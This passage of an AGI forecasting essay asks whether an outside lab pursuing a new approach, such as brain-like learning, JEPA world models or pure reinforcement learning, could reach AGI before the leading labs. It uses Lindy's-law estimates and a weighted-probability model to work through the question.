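The reader's objection is especially important here because it implies that the advantage returns to whoever owns the most chips. Suppose the new method's compute efficiency improves threefold a year, as it does for language models. If a small group could train a system with 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a lab with a thousand times as much compute could have trained it about six years earlier, had it been trying. Byrnes's small group gets there first only if the method improves much more suddenly than that, or if the leaders ignore it.

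The same reader pointed out that computers took many years to pass through the human range at Go. Byrnes answered that language models are like the older Go programs, and the new method is like AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world champion. The reader replied that, on that analogy, language models would automate a substantial share of human work before the new method arrived. If they could do most intellectual work, they would already be AGI by the definition used here, and a leading lab would probably have built them.

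Another reader questioned the small amount of hardware. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, the memory of 1,250 H100s. Byrnes's compute estimate is also at least 50 times lower than the 10^24 FLOP that Cotra estimated for a human brain by the age of 30. But errors of this size would not help the leaders much, because a start-up with a billion dollars can afford 1,250 chips, and one reader, using a lower estimate of the brain's computation, estimated that a human lifetime's worth would cost about $200,000.

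Some readers doubted that anyone would find the method soon, given how long neuroscientists have been looking. Others noted that several alternatives to the Transformer perform about as well but not clearly better, which suggests that most gains come from scale. (Somebody else replied that all these designs might share the same flaw.)

The brain is good evidence that a better learning method exists, but much weaker evidence that the method is simple enough for a small group to find or that it would work cheaply from the start. Language models also haven't obviously stalled since Byrnes wrote, as the rising record score on Epoch AI's index shows.

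### Two labs betting against language models

AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence are the best-known labs trying a new approach. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs after leaving Meta, considers language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He wants to build world models, which Fortune (2025) describes as systems that understand physics, keep a lasting memory and plan complex actions instead of just predicting the next word. A world model predicts how a situation will develop and how an action would change it, so the system can compare plans before acting.

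AMI is starting from JEPA, a design LeCun introduced in 2022. JEPA converts a video into a more compact internal description, discards details that nobody can predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, and predicts the rest. Predicting every pixel would waste computation on those details. In December 2025, LeCun and some of the engineers who later joined AMI published a version with 1.6 billion parameters that handles both images and text. According to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, it matched the best two-billion-parameter models at understanding images while using 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. The saving is useful, but a model that matches other small models at describing images is still far from AGI.

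AMI had no product or published results of its own when investors gave it $1.03 billion in March 2026. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company was starting with fundamental research and couldn't release a product in three months, as an ordinary AI start-up could, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*.

David Silver, who led the research behind AlphaGo and AlphaZero, founded Ineffable Intelligence because he thinks language models are limited by the human knowledge they learn from. He is betting on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns from the rewards it receives. Huang and Lin, writing for Sequoia, one of the company's investors, say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that its system will do no pretraining or imitation and will learn everything from the consequences of its actions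 in a world built to teach it.

Building that world may be the hardest part. In Go, a program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine who won. Most intellectual work has no such simulator, and people often disagree about whether someone did it well.

Like Byrnes's brain-like method, Silver's plan avoids imitation, but he doesn't expect it to be cheap. His lab, Ineffable, raised $1.1 billion and will run on Google's cloud computers with Nvidia's newest chips, a scale he says the work requires (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). If he is right, Ineffable will have the usual problem of competing with richer labs, which is partly why FutureSearch gives both start-ups late dates.

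The leaders also know a good deal about both approaches. Kahn reported that four of the six "cofounders" Ineffable announced in September had worked with Silver at DeepMind. Many of their former colleagues know the same methods. AMI plans to release code openly, so the leaders will be able to use it.

### How soon might a replacement arrive?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander replies to people who think AGI is far away because it needs a new approach. He accepts for the sake of argument that language models will fall short, and asks how long a replacement would take. To estimate this, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last.

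The rule follows from one assumption, that today is a random moment in the life of the current approach. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the approach is t years old, a successor will arrive within s years only if that share is at least t ÷ (t + s). So

chance of a successor within s years = 1 − t ÷ (t + s) = s ÷ (t + s)

The Transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives a 25% chance (3 ÷ 12) of an equally important replacement within three years and a 50% chance (9 ÷ 18) within nine. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so he gets a 25% chance of a replacement as important as deep learning within about five years and a 50% chance within 16. The next table adds two other landmarks from his list.

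| What AGI would need to replace | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| The Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| The multi-layer neural network (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

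The answer depends mostly on which step the forecaster thinks was wrong. Alexander uses the second and third rows because LeCun objects specifically to language models, while the critic Gary Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. In both cases, Alexander finds a decent chance of a replacement within three to five years, which is about when many people who believe in language models expect AGI.

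We learn nothing about AI by checking the rule against history, because the rule would pass on any history. Alexander's list, for example, has a 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010. Throughout that gap, a forecaster using the rule would have given a 25% chance that the next landmark would arrive within a third of the time elapsed since the last one. The next landmark was that close for the last 11 years, about a quarter of the gap. In the seven-year gap before the Transformer, it was that close for the last 21 months, again a quarter.

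The estimate depends on whether 2026 is a random moment. Alexander thinks a replacement will come sooner than the rule suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI itself will soon help them. A forecaster could instead argue that the easy ideas have already been found, so a replacement will take longer. The 25% is also the chance of an approach as important as the Transformer, which still might not lead to AGI. If only one in three such approaches led to AGI, the chance of finding the right one within three years would be about 8%.

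### Could the leaders simply adopt it?

Alexander also argues that today's leaders could benefit from a new approach. Developers spent most of the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT increasing the scale of their models. Today's leaders already have the computers, so he expects any of them willing to bet on a new approach to give it enough compute quickly. If language models stop improving, he imagines that progress would resume after a few months of confusion while the leaders try the alternatives they already know about.

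Past cases are mixed. OpenAI kept its method for training reasoning models secret, but DeepSeek published a working one within four months. Google, however, took more than two years to catch up after ChatGPT's release, even though it had invented the Transformer.

Reasoning models are the better guide to how alert the leaders are now. But they were an addition to language models, and a lab could build one with the staff, data and software it already had. A system like Silver's would replace much more of what labs already have, so the leaders would probably need longer to copy it.

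The leading labs may also be slow to look for a new approach. Alexander himself says they won't risk pursuing one while language models keep improving with scale. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and left to found a start-up, said the fundamental research he wanted to do was no longer possible at such a commercial company, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Both points make it more likely that somebody outside the lead will find a new approach first.

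To win with a new idea, an outside lab must both find it and keep it from the leaders until the lab has built AGI. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the idea comes from an outside lab, and that the leaders could then learn it at any time, after a year on average, and would win once they did. If an outside lab finds the idea and needs D years to finish, its chance of staying ahead is e^(−D).

| Time the outside lab needs to finish | Chance of staying ahead | Chance that an outside lab both finds the idea and wins |
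|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 61% | 49% |
| 1 year | 37% | 29% |
| 2 years | 14% | 11% |

Byrnes's range of zero to two years covers nearly every possible answer. The table underrates outside labs if he is right about compute, because the leaders' data centres would then do little to help the leaders catch up. It overrates outside labs if the secret lasts only about as long as OpenAI's did.

An outside lab can occasionally overtake the leaders using an idea it didn't have first. OpenAI was still behind Google when Google published the Transformer, but OpenAI made better use of it. That depends on the leaders neglecting a good idea, which they are less likely to do now that they have seen Google fall behind by doing so.

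### Do small teams make the breakthroughs?

People who favour outside labs can also appeal to a large study of science. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They gave each work a disruption score based on how later works cite it:

D = (i − j) ÷ (i + j + k)

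Here i is the number of later works that cite the work but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only the references. If 60 later papers cite a paper alone, 20 cite it along with its references and 20 cite only the references, the paper scores (60 − 20) ÷ 100, or 0.4. A score of 1 means every later work counted cites the new work and none of its references, and −1 means every one cites both.

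Smaller teams scored higher, while larger teams tended to develop existing ideas. The difference appears even between teams of one and ten people, according to The Conversation.

Later critics of the score have objected that it depends on the length of a paper's reference list. With a longer list, later papers are more likely to cite something on it. If that moved 20 papers in the example from i to j and added 40 to k, the score would fall from 0.4 to zero, although the paper's idea hadn't changed. A paper with no recorded references scores 1 if anyone cites it, even if the database has lost the list. If team size is related to the length of the list or the quality of the records, some of the difference in scores between small and large teams comes from the measure.

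Even if small teams produced every new approach, that would be weak evidence about which lab will build AGI, because large labs have small teams too. Eight people at Google wrote the Transformer paper. A leading lab can have dozens of teams that size and give each far more compute than a university could.

A team can also displace earlier papers without building the first working system. AGI may need a disruptive idea followed by years of development, and this study associates development with large teams. Evans advises funders to back many small, separate efforts and expects most to fail, according to UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*. This supports giving weight to small labs as a group, but not expecting much from any particular one.

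### Combining the two cases

A forecaster doesn't have to decide whether language models can become AGI. The chance that an outside lab comes first is a weighted average of two cases:

chance = p × a + (1 − p) × b

A forecaster might think there is a 30% chance that AGI comes from a new approach, and give an outside lab a 40% chance of being first if it does and a 5% chance if AGI comes from the current approach. The lab's overall chance of being first is then 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 15.5%. The new approach accounts for 12 of those 15.5 percentage points, even though the forecaster thinks it is less likely than the current one to produce AGI.

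The other rows below are rough versions of the views above, and neither Byrnes nor Alexander has given these numbers.

| View | New approach (p) | Outside lab first, new approach (a) | Outside lab first, current approach (b) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 30% | 40% | 5% | 15.5% |
| A believer in Byrnes's argument | 90% | 80% | 5% | 72.5% |
| A sceptic who expects the leaders to adopt any new approach | 50% | 10% | 3% | 6.5% |
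| A sceptic who expects language models to be enough | 5% | 40% | 5% | 6.8% |

The two sceptics get almost the same answer for different reasons. The first thinks AGI is as likely as not to need a new approach, but this hardly matters because the leaders would probably get there first either way. If a and b were equal, p wouldn't matter at all. So somebody who argues for outside labs has to show that language models will fail and also explain why OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wouldn't be first with whatever replaces them.

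p should also depend on the date. AGI can't come from an approach that nobody has found, so the chance of a successor to the Transformer by a given date is a rough ceiling for p. By Lindy's law, that ceiling is 25% for AGI in 2029 and 69% for AGI in 2046. If a and b stay at 40% and 5%, an outside lab's chance of being first is at most about 14% for AGI in 2029 and 29% for AGI in 2046.
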